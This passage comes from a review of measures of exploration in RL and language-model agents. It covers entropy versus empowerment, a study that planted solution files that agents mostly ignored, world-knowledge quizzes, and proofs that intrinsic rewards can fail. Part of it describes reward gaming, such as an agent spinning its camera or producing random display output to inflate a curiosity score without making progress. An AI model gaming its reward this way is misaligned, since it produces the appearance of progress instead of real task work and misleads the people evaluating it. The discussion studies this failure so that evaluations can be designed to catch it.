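Lidayan and colleagues also followed the measures over time. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. They conclude that variety may be the better guide early in exploration and control the better guide later. But entropy is a logarithm and their empowerment is a sum, which by itself could produce these shapes. Suppose a player has visited 10, then 100, then 200 states equally often, and each adds 1 bit of empowerment:

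| States visited | Entropy (nats) | Effective number | Total empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 5.3 | 200 | 200 |

The entropy curve flattens even though variety and control grow at the same pace. Plotting the effective number of states next to empowerment would show whether the players had run out of new states.

APT scored below the other two trained agents on all three measures, including entropy, which it was trained to increase. One likely reason is that its reward used a learned representation of the game, while the evaluation used inventory, status and the object in front of the player. An agent could raise that reward by seeing varied surroundings without ever making a tool. APT may also have learned poorly within a million steps.

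The strongest correlation in the paper, 0.8, was between children's mean achievement score and the share of their remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!" Questions showed no such link, and neither did adults' remarks about goals. The finding is of interest for agents that write their own goals in language, but it comes from only ten children who talked to themselves while playing, and the paper describes the analysis as exploratory.

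### Finding something without using it

Measures of discovery usually assume that an agent can use whatever appears in its log. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this assumption by placing complete solutions in the environments of language-model agents. The agents had tasks, so they were not exploring on their own, but the design separates noticing something from encountering it.

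The researchers used three sets of tasks: command-line work (Terminal-Bench), faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) and everyday errands with simulated apps (AppWorld). In the first two, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted a discovery when the file name or description appeared in the agent's view, and an interaction when the agent then referred to the file or command in an action, for example to open or run it.

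| Model and tasks | Discovered | Interacted | Task success without / with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% / 55.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% / 46.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% / 43.1% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% / 62.0% |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% / 63.5% |
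| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 100% | 0.3% | 63.3% / 62.3% |

The file name made little difference. In a separate test on SWE-Bench, one agent interacted with a file called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in only 7% of runs.

To check whether the agents had suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning that followed each ignored discovery. It found no case of suspicion, and the agents rarely said that they preferred their own approach. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of these runs never mentioned the solution. The agents were also able to use it. When the instructions told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file, its success on Terminal-Bench rose from 55.9% to 81.7%.

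On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate rose from 11% with little reasoning to 37% with a lot. An instruction to investigate every discovered file raised the rate from 23% to 37%, and success on the original tasks from 40% to 44.5%. Stronger models that reason more may therefore do better than the ones tested.

Engländer and colleagues also claim that making agents more curious consistently improves their performance, but one of their results contradicts this. Giving agents a file editor as well as the command line raised their success on SWE-Bench but lowered the share of discovered solutions they used, so a specialised tool can improve an agent's performance while making it less attentive to things outside its task.

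Training had a similar effect. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of them on the first attempt, compared with 35% for a model trained on a broader set, but it used the planted solution less often, in 3.7% of runs compared with 6.3%. Ye and colleagues found a similar drop in Exploration Checkpoint Coverage after training on tasks.

An evaluator of free exploration can make the same distinction by recording, for each checkpoint, when it first appeared in the agent's observations and when the agent first did something because of it. If an agent sees a locked chest in the first hour and never tries a key, a coverage measure may count the chest even though the agent has gained nothing from finding it.

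### Quizzing an agent about its world

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tested agents' knowledge directly. They built 30 text worlds of 3 to 20 rooms each, with locked doors and containers, useful objects and distractors. The agents first attempted a total of 224 tasks designed to take them through as much of each world as possible. They then answered 1,967 questions about where objects were, how rooms connected, the direction from one room to another, which key fitted which lock, and whether things were locked or open.

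A program generated the questions and checked the answers against the game's data, so no language model had to judge them. The program also checked whether the agent had seen the evidence needed to answer each question. For example, if the agent had never entered the kitchen, the correct answer to a question about an apple there was that the question couldn't be answered.

The table compares four models without an added memory system.

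| Model | Task success | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks had the highest quiz score, and the one that completed the most had the lowest. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy worlds and far fewer in the hard ones, but its quiz score changed little. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment.

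The scores diverge, but the quiz score is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because an agent that never left the first room could correctly answer "not answerable" to most questions. Qwen3-32B may have scored well partly because it saw less, which made "not answerable" the right answer more often. An evaluator should instead report how many questions the agent's experience made answerable, which measures exploration, and the share of those it answered correctly, which measures retention.

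The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that the main obstacle is a lack of exploration rather than poor memory. The models did worst on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, scoring between 28% and 44%. But the scoring already adjusts for boxes the agent never tried to open, so a low score means that the agent forgot what it saw, reasoned badly, or guessed when it should have said it didn't know.

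The method would suit agents without tasks well, because the evaluator can write the quiz from the environment's data without restricting how the agent explores. But quizzes test knowledge rather than skill, so an agent could correctly answer which key opens a chest and still be unable to reach the chest. Tests of later use, such as the one Ye and colleagues ran with their explorers' notes, do measure skill. They can be too easy to separate agents well, however, as LMA3's 69 kitchen goals were.

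### Why a good predictor can fail as a reward

A correlation between a measure and achievement across existing agents describes only the behaviours those agents produced. Training agents to maximise the measure produces new behaviours, selected because they score well, and the correlation may not hold for them.

Suppose an agent's entropy score is the sum of two parts, one from progress through the game and one from pointless camera movement. Five existing agents get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units from progress, and each gets 1 unit from camera movement. Their scores are 2 to 6, which correlate perfectly with progress. A new agent, trained to maximize the score, learns to spin the camera and gets 1 unit from progress and 9 from camera movement. It has the highest score, 10, although it has made no more progress than the weakest of the original five. The correlation among those five couldn't reveal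 this problem because they all had the same amount of camera movement.

An agent can score high on a measure without exploring much. The random agent in Minecraft had the highest entropy and information gain of the five agents there, probably because random camera movement produces many different images. Agents trained on mutual information can also score high by learning to hold slightly different poses.

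*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that such failures can occur even when an agent learns perfectly. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display stays off. In play mode, the machine never reveals this, but its display keeps showing digits in random colours, and the digits depend on which buttons the agent presses. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, and it can notice the alarm in both modes.

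They compare the two choices by asking whether one agent's record could stand in for the other's. From the inspecting agent's record, anyone could produce a realistic play record by copying the alarm signals and generating the display from the known rule. The reverse is impossible, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. If an agent inspects with probability s, the worst-case error in reproducing the inspection result is

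D = (1 − s) / 2.

Inspecting is strictly more informative than not inspecting, because an agent that always inspects has an error of 0, while one that never does has an error of 1/2, no better than guessing.

Several common rewards nevertheless favour playing:

- A bonus for rarely seen observations favours the display, because it keeps producing different digits and colours. Over any run of at least 64 steps, every agent that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.
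- A reward for surprise favours the display because its colours are random.
- Empowerment favours it because the agent controls the digit, which is worth 1 bit each time the display is active.

Unlike with the noisy television, the agent in the third case has real control over the display, so checking for control would not expose the problem.

The evaluation measures would also rank the two agents wrongly. If the playing agent presses its two play buttons equally often, its effective number of observations over a long run is about 2.9. For the inspecting agent, the number is close to 1 because its record is almost all zeros.

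Information gain does better here. If the agent keeps correct probabilities for all the ways the alarm might behave, rewarding the reduction in its uncertainty favours inspection over any finite run. Viteri and colleagues also prove more generally that a policy that acquires strictly more evidence always has a higher total information gain, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, and later gains count as much as early ones.

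That guarantee doesn't extend to some methods with similar names, which reward the size of each change in the agent's beliefs by adding up how far every probability moved. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four unknown bits. Learning all four bits at once moves the probability of the true world from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, a total change of 1.875. Learning three of the bits one at a time changes the probabilities by 1 each time, for a total of 3, so the agent gets a higher reward for learning less. Information gain correctly gives the first option more, 4 bits compared with 3.

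The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows which worlds are possible and how likely each is. An evaluator who counts distinct transitions between images, as in the Atari study, has no such model, so random static would keep raising the count.

These proofs concern small worlds designed to separate the rewards, and agents that maximise them exactly. They show that failure is possible, but not how often it happens in a game like Crafter. To find out, an evaluator can train new agents on the measure and recalculate the correlation among only those agents, using an outcome the training didn't reward, such as a quiz or a set of later tasks. If the agents that score highest on the measure no longer do best on that outcome, the measure may still be useful for describing agents trained in other ways, but evaluators shouldn't use it to compare agents trained on it.
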